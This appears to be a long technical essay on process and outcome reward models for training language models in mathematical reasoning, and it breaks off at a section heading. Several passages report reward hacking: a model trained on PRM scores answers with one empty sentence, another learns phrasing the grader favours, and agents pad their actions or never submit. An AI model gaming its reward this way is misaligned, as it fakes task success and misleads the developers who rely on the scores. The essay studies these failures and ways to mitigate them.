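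The experiment by Uesato and colleagues is a weak test of process reward models (PRMs) because their PRM was similar to the outcome reward model (ORM) before the step labels had any effect. Annotators had marked only 1,560 solutions, or 9,856 steps, which was too few to train a PRM from scratch, so the PRM started from the ORM's parameters. Uesato and colleagues also warn that arithmetic may make outcome supervision look better than it would in other domains, because a wrong step in a word problem usually leads to a wrong answer. Where bad methods can produce good-looking results, outcome labels teach an ORM less about which steps are good.

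### What 800,000 step labels bought

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. A version of GPT-4 generated solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. People labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The training set had about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

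The team mostly had people label "convincing" wrong answers, meaning solutions that the current PRM rated highly although the final answer was wrong. The PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each of them, so each label was likely to help correct it. In a smaller experiment, this selection reduced the amount of labelled data needed by a factor of about 2.6.

For the test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and each reward model picked its favourite. The PRM's choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. The PRM also led on recent exams that the generator couldn't have met in pretraining, here with 100 solutions per question:

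| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, so what it learned from MATH transferred badly. The PRM beat majority voting by only three questions in calculus and two in physics, so its lead is less impressive than it looks in percentages.

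None of this isolates the effect of marking steps. The ORM had trained on different solutions, about ten times as many of them, and its answer-key labels counted lucky solutions as correct. Paying people to label enough data for a fair comparison would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues had the large PRM do the labelling. They took models pretrained with about 200 times less compute, sampled up to 200 solutions per problem and trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

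- Step labels from the large PRM, up to the first step it rejected. It rejected a step if it gave "negative" a probability above 20%.
- One label per solution from the large PRM, "correct" only if it accepted every step.
- One label per solution from the answer key.

The small reward model trained on step labels was best at choosing solutions at every amount of data. The one trained on whole-solution labels from the large PRM came second, and the one that relied on the answer key came third. The large PRM also supplied the step labels, so the gap between the first two models is the cleanest evidence in either study that knowing where a mistake lies helps a reward model learn.

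This experiment is itself distillation, with the large PRM as the teacher and the small reward models as students that learn from its yes-or-no labels rather than its probabilities. Process supervision in this form measures resemblance to a teacher, which itself learned from steps marked by people. However, the final test used real answers, so a student gained nothing there by copying the teacher's mistakes.

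Lightman and colleagues think the two studies are compatible. In their small-scale results, a little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made. Process supervision does better than outcome supervision as the number of labels increases. Their explanation seems only partly right to me, because the two studies used different data and different problems.

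Both studies share a more important limit. Lightman and colleagues state that they never trained the generator by reinforcement learning. Their PRM only selected among solutions from a fixed model, which could not adapt to the PRM's weaknesses. In one problem, two people swap coloured balls between bags, and the PRM accepted a solution that counted five favourable outcomes instead of ten. A fixed generator produces such a solution only by accident, but a model trained on the PRM's scores gets a reward for it and will write more like it.

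### Why DeepSeek set PRMs aside

The best-known reasoning model of early 2025 did without step scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a first version, R1-Zero, whose only rewards were for a correct final answer and the right format. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times, 16 in this case, and compares the attempts with each other:

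A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The advantage A_i sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of attempt i. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and a right answer earns 1, each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good step or a bad one.

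With this crude signal, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature*, also reports its score on MATH-500, the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues had held out. R1-Zero scored 95.9% with single attempts, while the PRM reached 78.2% with 1,860 attempts per problem. The underlying models are too different for this to be a comparison of methods, but it shows that a model can learn to solve these problems without step labels.

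DeepSeek lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or judge whether it is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. A model can also hack the reward, raising its score without getting better at the task. DeepSeek considers this inevitable with a learned PRM, and retraining the PRM in response takes more compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek still found PRMs good at reranking finished answers and guiding a search, and didn't rule out that they could work in training.

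The objection about reward hacking applies to all learned graders. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek used reward models to judge helpfulness and safety. The second stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because longer use risked hacking. Guo and colleagues name "a reliable verifier" as one of three things needed for this kind of training, along with hard questions and enough compute.

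### Training a model on PRM scores alone

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) demonstrate reward hacking in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on AIME problems, using a PRM's score as the only reward, and tracked the model's real accuracy alongside that score.

With a PRM called Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. With a PRM from the Qwen family, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which contained no false steps for this PRM to detect.

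The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because AIME problems are nearly hopeless for a model this small. Other researchers trained the same model on MATH and grade-school problems with answer checks, and it still scored between 0% and 3.3% on AIME. The solutions the model wrote after training with Skywork are better evidence. Tiwari and colleagues reworded them without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from wording. Rewording ordinary solutions barely changes the scores that a larger Skywork PRM gives them, which suggests that the model had learned phrases that the PRM used in training scored highly. The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but it doesn't show good reasoning, because the answers were still wrong.

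Part of the problem may be how training adds up the scores. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that point on, so each extra step with a positive score increases the total. Four steps at 0.9 add up to 3.6, while eight padded ones at 0.6 add up to 4.8. Cheng, Li and colleagues argue in *Stop Summation* (2025) that this is the main cause of PRM hacking, and credit a step with the lowest future score instead. That removes the reward for padding, but a model can still be rewarded for saying nothing. In the experiment above, the model collapsed to one sentence even though the Qwen PRM already used the lowest score.

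Cheng and colleagues also compared the two approaches directly under reinforcement learning, which the early studies had not done. They trained a PRM on Lightman and colleagues' step labels and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer checks only | 48.3% |
| PRM scores only | 49.3% |
| Both | 53.3% |

The PRM-only figure comes from before reward hacking began, so a developer would have to know when to stop training to match it. The one-point lead is also too small to show which method is better. Combining the PRM with answer checks clearly works better than using either alone, and a tenth of the usual amount of answer checks was enough to keep training stable for 500 steps.

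Agents also hack process rewards outside mathematics. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that got process rewards for good habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its work. Late in training, the agent overdid these habits and ran out of its allowed interactions. Its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. It failed to finish 44.1% of its attempts, compared with 0.3% for an agent rewarded only for results.

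### Combining step scores with answer checks

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) tests the formula

R = λ × R_process + (1 − λ) × R_outcome

with λ set to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The weight matters a great deal. At λ = 0.9, a wrong solution with a process score of 0.9 earns 0.81, which is more than the 0.73 for a right solution with a process score of 0.7. At λ = 0.1, the same two solutions earn 0.09 and 0.97.

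The weight can also change during training. In the video-editing experiment, the researchers reduced the process weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, just before the point where the outcome reward had started to fall in an earlier run. This reduced the hacking, and the agent kept the useful habits it had learned early on. A new task would probably need its own trial run to set the schedule.

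A stricter solution is a gate, which lets step scores count only under a stated condition. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses them only when answer checks give GRPO nothing to learn from. If every attempt at a question fails, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero. For a model that solves a problem once in 100 tries, all the attempts fail in about 85% of groups of 16. The paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems before training, and still did on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

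VeriGate handles each group of attempts as follows:

- If some attempts are right and some wrong, it uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM.
- If all are right, it also leaves the PRM out.
- If all are wrong, it gives each step the sum of its own PRM score and those of all later steps, then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation.

Step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 become totals of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2 before that last adjustment. Training then makes tokens in steps with above-average totals more probable and other tokens less probable. The adjustment cancels any trick that raises all the totals for a question equally, but not padding, because an extra well-scored step raises the totals only within its own solution. Cheng and colleagues' objection to summing therefore still applies.

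In experiments with the small model, Agrawal and colleagues separate the gate's effect from that of the rest of the method. The last column shows the average across six mathematics tests.

| Reward during training | AMC | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks only (GRPO) | 15.1 | 39.8 | 24.8 |
| One PRM score per solution | 3.6 | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| One PRM score per solution, with the gate | 25.3 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
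| VeriGate without the gate | 7.2 | 34.0 | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.7 | 41.6 | 27.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the gate. With it, the crudest use of a PRM helps slightly instead of badly hurting performance, and the more careful step-by-step credit adds only another point. The overall gain over plain GRPO is modest, at 3.0 points for this model and 1.6 for one with 7 billion parameters. The paper's headline figures of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains, inflated by a jump from 15.1 to 27.7 on one test. A corrected version of GRPO with no PRM averaged 26.6 and beat VeriGate on MATH-500.

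To check for reward hacking, Agrawal and colleagues scored the solutions with a different PRM. The model trained on whole-solution PRM scores got 0.51 from the PRM used in training but only 0.03 from the other one. The VeriGate model got 0.20 and 0.14. Its score held up better under the independent PRM, as we would expect if its solutions had really improved, but both models answered fewer than 2% of the questions in this test correctly.

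Other researchers put the gate the other way round. In *StructReward* (2026), step scores count only if the final answer is right:

R = 0.10 F + 0.25 A + 0.75 × A × S × (1 + 0.15 C)

F is the score for correct formatting, A for a correct answer, S for steps that match a reference solution, and C for agreement between the last step and the stated answer. If each runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer earns at most 0.10 however good its steps are, a right answer with no matching steps earns up to 0.35, and a right answer with perfect steps earns about 1.21. But S compares the steps with only one reference solution, so a valid solution that takes a different route scores lower. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes Posterior GRPO, a method for programming that similarly rewards good reasoning only when the finished program is correct.

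VeriGate's gate helps a model that can't yet solve a question, but it relies on the PRM where PRMs are least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores matched real correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 and much less well on harder problem sets. StructReward's gate is safer and improves the reasoning behind right answers, but it gives almost no help when every attempt fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, describes the same problem with strict answer gates in web agents. Without any gate, an agent learns to keep filling in form fields without ever pressing "submit". With a strict gate, a beginner that always fails gets no signal. The guide recommends a soft gate early on and a hard one once the model sometimes succeeds. It also recommends using a teacher's token probabilities as a process reward, which needs no separately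 trained grader, provided the teacher is sound.

### PRMs in late 2026

Most recent work on building better PRMs tries to avoid the need for human step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train a model to reason about a solution, mark each step and then predict whether the final answer is right. Only the last prediction earns a reward, but the step marks improve too. Uesato and colleagues noticed something similar in their ORM four years earlier. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on only about 3,200 solutions, performs strongly on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. *SPRM* (November 2026) divides the credit for a final result among the steps that led to it, and reports better error-finding and better selection among finished solutions than earlier open PRMs. Both kinds of test use existing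 solutions, so a high score is good evidence that a PRM can choose between answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues used theirs, but little evidence that it would stay reliable as the reward for a model in training.

Reasoning models have also made the old definition of a correct step harder to apply. R1-Zero learned to stop partway through a solution, write "wait" and recheck its work. Under Uesato and colleagues' labelling rule, every step after the first major mistake counts as incorrect, even a step that corrects the mistake, so a PRM trained on such labels would give self-correction low scores. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) addresses this by modelling how a solution can go wrong at one step and recover at a later one, and by training on both step labels and final answers. If the baker's solution went on to say "24 − 15 is 9, not 12" and finished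 with 3, this approach could mark the correction as right and the original subtraction as wrong.

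## Who supplies the step labels when people are too expensive?

Few developers can pay people for 800,000 step labels, as OpenAI did. They can instead combine an answer key with repeated attempts, use a stronger model's judgement, or train with labels for final answers only. A PRM built in one of these ways may be good at picking right answers but poor at finding mistakes, because the labels don't all measure the same thing.

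### Finishing the solution many times

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. A language model called the completer reads the problem and the solution up to that step, then finishes it N times. A program compares the N answers with the answer key. Estimating the step's quality from repeated random trials like this is called Monte Carlo estimation. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that end in the right answer, and its hard label is "correct" if at least one of them does.

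With eight continuations per step, the baker's faulty solution might get these labels:

| Step | Continuations that reach 3 | Soft label | Hard label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | Correct | Correct |
| 24 − 15 = 12 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | Correct | Incorrect |
| 12 ÷ 3 = 4 | 0 of 8 | 0 | Incorrect | Incorrect |

After the faulty subtraction, six continuations use 12. The other two recheck the subtraction, get 9 and reach the right answer. Because they succeed, the faulty step gets a hard label of "correct", and the first step labeled as an error is the division, where the arithmetic is fine. The soft label for the subtraction is low, as it should be, but the first line also loses an eighth of its score because one continuation went wrong later.

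With more continuations, a wrong step is more likely to get a hard label of "correct". If the completer repairs a mistake one time in ten, the chance that at least one continuation repairs it is 34% with 4 continuations, 57% with 8 and 81% with 16. Wang, Li and colleagues compared their hard labels with human labels on 160 steps from grade-school problems. The labels agreed 86% of the time with four continuations and less often with more. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew, but PRMs trained on soft and hard labels performed about equally well.

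Finishing every solution from every step takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces it with OmegaPRM, an algorithm that uses binary search to find the first error in a wrong solution. It starts by generating continuations from the midpoint. If any of them reaches the correct answer, it looks for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first. A 16-step solution needs about 32 continuations instead of 128. OmegaPRM also stores the continuations and starts new searches from them, and it produced 75 times as many labels as step-by-step checking for the same computation. However, if a continuation corrects a mistake made in the first half, the algorithm searches the wrong half.

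In Monte Carlo labelling, the PRM learns to predict how often a second model, the completer, succeeds. Measuring that success rate requires the answer key. This isn't distillation, because the PRM doesn't learn to match the completer's text or probabilities. A stronger completer would change the labels even if the steps stayed the same.

These labels work well for choosing between solutions. When LLaMA2-70B generated 256 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, majority voting solved 39.4%, an ORM 40.4% and the Math-Shepherd PRM 44.5%. Used as a reward in reinforcement learning, the same kind of PRM raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for an ORM. Both teams got better results with automatic labels than with OpenAI's human ones. In Luo and colleagues' test on MATH-500, Gemini Pro scored 67.2% with majority voting, 67.6% when a PRM trained on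 human labels weighted the votes, and 69.4% with OmegaPRM.

### Asking a stronger model

A developer can also have a large language model label the steps in each solution, then train a smaller PRM on those labels. This is a form of distillation in which the smaller PRM is the student. *SCAN* (2025) describes it as passing on a large model's ability to detect errors. Lightman and colleagues similarly used a large PRM to label solutions for training smaller PRMs, but the large PRM had first been trained on human labels.

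Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared sources of labels by training 7-billion-parameter PRMs on each. In one test, each PRM chose among eight solutions and was scored only on whether the chosen solution's final answer was correct. In the other, ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions and the accuracy on sound ones, so a PRM that accepts every solution scores zero.

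| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Accuracy of chosen answers | ProcessBench F1 | F1 on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 19.8 |
| A 72-billion-parameter model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 36.1 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 44.3 |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. The PRMs differ only slightly when used to choose answers, and none of them beats majority voting, which scores 66.2%. Their differences in finding errors are large, and human labels give the best results there with less than a third of the data.

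Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by separating a PRM, which should judge the current step, from a value model, which predicts future success. Training on Monte Carlo labels produces a value model. Predicting success helps in a test of final answers, where a PRM gets no credit for rejecting a right answer with faulty reasoning. On ProcessBench solutions of that kind, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels. The earlier results in which Monte Carlo labels beat human labels came from tests of final answers, so they provide little evidence about which labels are better for process supervision.

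The researchers' remedy is consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed, and a PRM trained on those found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM, built with this filter, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the judge it learned from. The student can beat its teacher because the answer key removes some of the teacher's mistakes. The student also started from a model specialised in mathematics, so the filter may not explain the whole improvement.

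A judge model can supply its reasoning as training data, as well as its labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) defines a generative PRM as one that writes a critique before judging a step. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write critiques of solutions from OpenAI's dataset. They kept 1,000 critiques that were short enough, had the right format and agreed with the human label on every step. Fine-tuning on these produced ThinkPRM, which used only about 8,000 of the dataset's human labels. On the hardest parts of ProcessBench, it scored up to 8 F1 points higher than a conventional PRM trained on all 712,000.

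This is off-policy distillation of written reasoning, filtered using human labels. Part of the benefit seems to come from teaching the models to give a usable verdict. Before training, they often got stuck in loops, solved the problem afresh instead of checking the solution, or gave their verdict in the wrong format. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 points from 1,000 examples, which is too few to teach it much mathematics. A written critique takes more computation than a single number, but a developer can let the PRM use more computation on hard cases.

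### Step marks from outcome labels

TIPS, a method Fan and colleagues published in September 2026, has a model mark steps before giving a verdict on the final answer, and rewards it only for the verdict. It uses neither a judge nor Monte Carlo labels. As in GRPO, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, so the step marks become more or less probable along with the verdict, although nobody checks them.

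The training solutions were for MATH problems, and each had one outcome label. All the models below have 4 billion parameters, except o1-mini and the 72-billion-parameter PRM.

| Grader | Training labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Thinking, untrained | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 Instruct, untrained | None | 63.8 |
| Qwen3 Instruct with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
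| Qwen3 Instruct with SCAN | Monte Carlo | 61.7 |
| Qwen3 Instruct with implicit rewards | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues' largest PRM (72 billion) | Monte Carlo and a judge | 78.3 |
| o1-mini as a judge | None | 87.9 |

The implicit-reward method calculates step scores from the ratio between two models' probabilities, without any written reasoning, but TIPS seems to depend on written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had the Instruct model output only its marks, it gained 0.7 points instead of 13.9. They also trained the same model to solve problems, which improved its performance on one of two competition tests but slightly lowered its ProcessBench score, to 62.8. The gain from TIPS therefore isn't just a gain in mathematical ability.

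Their theoretical explanation is a lower limit on how much the reasoning must reveal about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

Z is the written reasoning, Y the true step labels and D whether the final answer is right. R is the model's internal representation before it starts writing, and P_e is how often its prediction is wrong. I stands for shared information, and H and H_b for uncertainty, all measured in bits. Suppose that before the model writes anything, the final answer is equally likely to be right or wrong (1 bit), the model's predictions are wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and knowing the step labels would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the step labels.

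But the formula doesn't guarantee that the model finds the right step. Reasoning that consisted only of a correct verdict on the final answer would satisfy it exactly, because knowing that a solution failed already gives some information about its steps. In practice, as training went on, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed better at predicting outcomes while its step marks got worse. A version of the same model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved at both. TIPS involves no teacher, but it depends on a habit of careful checking that some models may have acquired through earlier distillation.

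Two people checked 60 verdicts from the trained Instruct model. It had found the first error in 47 and explained it correctly in 38 of those. The method helps less with agents, where the Thinking model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, and then there may be no wrong step to find.

Developers can also use outcome labels to stretch a small supply of human ones. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses 20% of OpenAI's labelled data and adds solutions with only outcome labels. For each step, its PRM estimates a break probability α (the step spoils a sound solution) and a repair probability β (the step fixes a spoiled one). The probability p that the solution is sound then changes as follows:

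p_t = p_(t−1) × (1 − α_t) + (1 − p_(t−1)) × β_t

If p is 0.98 before the baker's faulty subtraction and that step has α = 0.9 and β = 0, p drops to about 0.10. A correction with α = 0 and β = 0.8 then raises p to 0.82. The final p depends on every earlier α and β, so an outcome label also trains the estimates for the earlier steps.

### Search as a teacher

Step scores can also guide the writing of a solution. The model proposes several versions of the next step, a PRM scores them, and the search continues from the one with the highest score. Suppose a problem takes four steps and the model gets each step right half the time. If it writes four complete solutions, or 16 steps, at least one solution is right 23% of the time. If it instead writes four candidates for each step, also 16 in total, and a perfect PRM picks a correct one whenever one exists, the search succeeds 77% of the time. Real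 PRMs make mistakes, so the true advantage is smaller.

A developer can then train the model on the solutions the search found, run a new search with the improved model, and repeat. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber named this loop expert iteration in 2017. Uesato and colleagues used a simple form of it, repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own solutions that reached the right answer. ReST-MCTS*, a method from 2024, uses process rewards to guide a tree search and trains the model on the results.

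The best-known example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Given a position, its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then explores 800 continuations, concentrating on promising moves. If 600 of them start with one move, 150 with another and 50 with a third, the search's distribution is 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. Training moves the network's probabilities towards that distribution, using the same cross-entropy loss that Hinton and colleagues used for soft labels. Expert iteration is therefore a form of distillation in which the teacher is the student combined with a search.

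The teacher has the same parameters as the student, so anything new has to come from elsewhere. One source is computation, because looking ahead can reveal that an attractive move loses. Another is an outside check, such as the rules of Go, which determine who won, or a mathematics answer key, which can show that a solution is wrong. If a PRM alone chooses the training examples, the model can also learn the PRM's mistakes in each round. Search can't find a step that the model never proposes. Luo and colleagues point out that a Go position offers at most 361 moves, while a language model can write an unlimited number of next steps, so a search tries only a small sample. Their OmegaPRM adapts AlphaGo's search but still needs questions with known answers.

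Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification is a similar loop for tasks without an answer key. In the amplification stage, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI assistant. For example, each copy might check one part of a long proof, and the person would combine their findings. In the distillation stage, a new assistant learns to give the combined answer directly. The person can then use copies of the new assistant to answer harder questions. Christiano compared the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, with the person and the copies taking the place of the search.

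Each round adds the person's way of splitting up the problem and more working time than any single copy had. It doesn't add an independent test of the result, so the next round can build on a mistake that wasn't caught. In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the idea on simple algorithmic tasks such as finding shortest paths. The models learned the tasks without seeing correct answers to the full problems. But a program did the splitting that a person would do in the real scheme, so the experiments didn't test how well people could split up less orderly questions.

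A third way to add something new is to bring in a stronger model where the student fails. *Recycling Failures* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a PRM to find the first error in a failed solution. DeepSeek-R1 then rewrites the solution from that point, and the student trains on the result. In the baker's problem, the student's "4 × 6 = 24" would stay and DeepSeek-R1 would supply the correct subtraction and division. Training on the student's own steps is on-policy reinforcement learning, and training on DeepSeek-R1's steps is off-policy distillation. The method increased the variety of the student's outputs by 13.5% compared with GRPO. It depends on the PRM locating the first error correctly, because if the PRM marks a later step, DeepSeek-R1 has to continue from a mistake.

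### Steps that depend on a picture

In a geometry problem with a diagram, a step can be wrong because the model miscalculated or misread the diagram. In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used Monte Carlo labels to train an 8-billion-parameter PRM for such problems. They sampled 16 continuations from each step and counted the step as correct if any reached the right answer. This gave them about 400,000 labelled solutions with 2 million steps, and only 10% of the steps counted as wrong.

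When VisualPRM chose among eight solutions, InternVL2.5-8B's average score across seven benchmarks rose from 32.8 to 41.2, and the 78-billion-parameter version's rose from 46.0 to 51.9. Much of the smaller model's gain came from having eight attempts, since majority voting scored only 2.4 points below VisualPRM and an outcome reward model 1.5 points below. With 128 attempts, the gaps widened to 3.1 points for majority voting and 4.3 for the outcome reward model.

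Wang, Gao and colleagues also had people mark 26,950 steps to create a test called VisualProcessBench. The annotators marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, but not whether an error came from seeing or from reasoning. VisualPRM's F1 score was 62.0, compared with 50 for random guessing and 60.3 for GPT-4o. (This F1 averages separate scores for right and wrong steps, so it isn't comparable with ProcessBench's.)

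Gui, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *RelPRM*, measured the two kinds of error separately. For each of 100 questions from VisualProcessBench, they wrote a right and a wrong version of one calculation and of one statement about the picture. VisualPRM scored the right version higher for 95% of the calculations but only 64% of the statements. In one example, changing "20 cos 60° = 10" to "= 11" cut the score from 0.818 to 0.037. Wrongly describing the side next to the marked angle as opposite it raised the score from 0.924 to 0.963.

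Gui and colleagues blame Monte Carlo labels for part of this. If an arrow points from A to B and a step has it backwards, later steps may never use that claim, so the continuations still reach the right answer. They instead generated diagrams with a program that stores every object's position and can check each statement directly. The program checks each operation separately, so it can pass a valid calculation based on an earlier mistake, such as the baker's division.

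The PRM also learns by self-distillation. It judges each step twice, once from the full picture and once from a version that makes irrelevant objects less prominent. The second judgement serves as the teacher for the first only when it is correct and more confident. Training also moves objects in the picture and rewards the PRM for changing its score only when the move changes whether the step is true.

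| Test | VisualPRM | RelPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations ranked correctly | 95% | 97% |
| Statements about the picture ranked correctly | 64% | 82% |
| VisualProcessBench F1 | 62.0 | 66.2 |

The improvement on VisualProcessBench is the more convincing evidence that the training carries over, because the benchmark's questions don't come from the program that made the training diagrams. RelPRM still gives one score per step, so a developer can't tell from a low score which kind of error the PRM found. *VRPRM* (2025) trains a PRM to write out its reasoning before it judges an image-based step, which could make the cause easier to see. *PaLMR* (2026) trains a vision-language model using GRPO, with separate rewards for reading the picture accurately and for getting the right answer.

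## Is copying a teacher's written reasoning a form of process supervision?

A developer with access to a strong reasoning model can train a student to copy that model's written solutions instead of using step labels. This resembles process supervision because the student sees an example of every step, but nobody grades the steps the student writes itself. The definition partly determines whether copying counts as process supervision. In practice, it matters more whether the student's own steps improve, and the evidence on that is mixed.

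### How training on traces works

The developer collects problems, has the teacher write one or more solutions to each, and usually discards those that end in a wrong answer. For a problem x and a solution y (the reasoning trace and the answer together), the student's loss is

L = −(1/|y|) × Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here |y| is the number of tokens, y_<t is the tokens before position t, and q is the student's probability. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote.

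Writing out the forward KL shows why Zucchet and Linderman can treat such fine-tuning as distillation from samples. If p(y | x) is the probability that the teacher writes solution y, then

KL(p || q) = Σ_y p(y | x) log p(y | x) − Σ_y p(y | x) log q(y | x)

Training can't change the first sum, which depends only on the teacher. The second is the average of log q over the teacher's solutions, which a developer can estimate by sampling some. The teacher's probabilities aren't needed, so this works even with a teacher that returns only text. (Dividing by |y| departs slightly from the formula, because tokens in short solutions then count for more.)

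Di, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* that the ideal student of several teachers is a weighted average of them. If two teachers each supply half the solutions, and one opens with algebra 80% of the time and the other 20%, the student should open with algebra half the time.

Filtering a teacher's solutions by their final answers changes what the student is trained to match. Suppose that 60 of a teacher's 100 solutions are sound, 10 reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and 30 are wrong. The filter removes the 30 wrong solutions but can't detect the 10 with faulty reasoning, which make up one in seven of those it keeps. Shortening traces to save computation adds another risk. *Compress-Distill* (2026) points out that a compressor could invent a constant or drop a case from a proof. An answer check made before compression wouldn't catch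 this, and the student would learn to imitate the flawed trace.

### Demonstrating a step and judging a step

Uesato and colleagues give the best argument for calling this process supervision. They class fine-tuning on complete solutions as the most process-based method they tested, because the student learns from the steps as well as the answer. This method produced far fewer reasoning errors than training on answers. Recent papers make similar claims in looser terms. *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the supporting facts and intermediate relations in a trace as its "process content". *TraceForge* (2026) also treats traces as supervision beyond the final answer, but uses the term "process supervision" only for training verifiers on step-level correctness labels.

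The argument against calling this process supervision is that the student gets no feedback on the line it got wrong, as in the baker's problem. Copying "24 − 15 = 9" makes the correct line more probable, but the student never trains on the lines that would follow its mistake.

Whether copying counts as process supervision also depends on where the traces came from. Uesato and colleagues used solutions written by people, who had to understand a step to write it. They also state that the classification depends on the whole procedure that produced the data, and that imitating traces selected by outcome "blurs together" with reinforcement learning. The training described in *DeepSeek-R1* used no step scores for mathematical reasoning. If a developer keeps R1's traces because their answers are right, the student gets a signal at every token, but only the answers have been checked for correctness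 at any stage. Copying human solutions can reasonably count as process supervision by demonstration, while copying answer-filtered machine traces is closer to outcome supervision passed on through imitation.

### What copying has achieved

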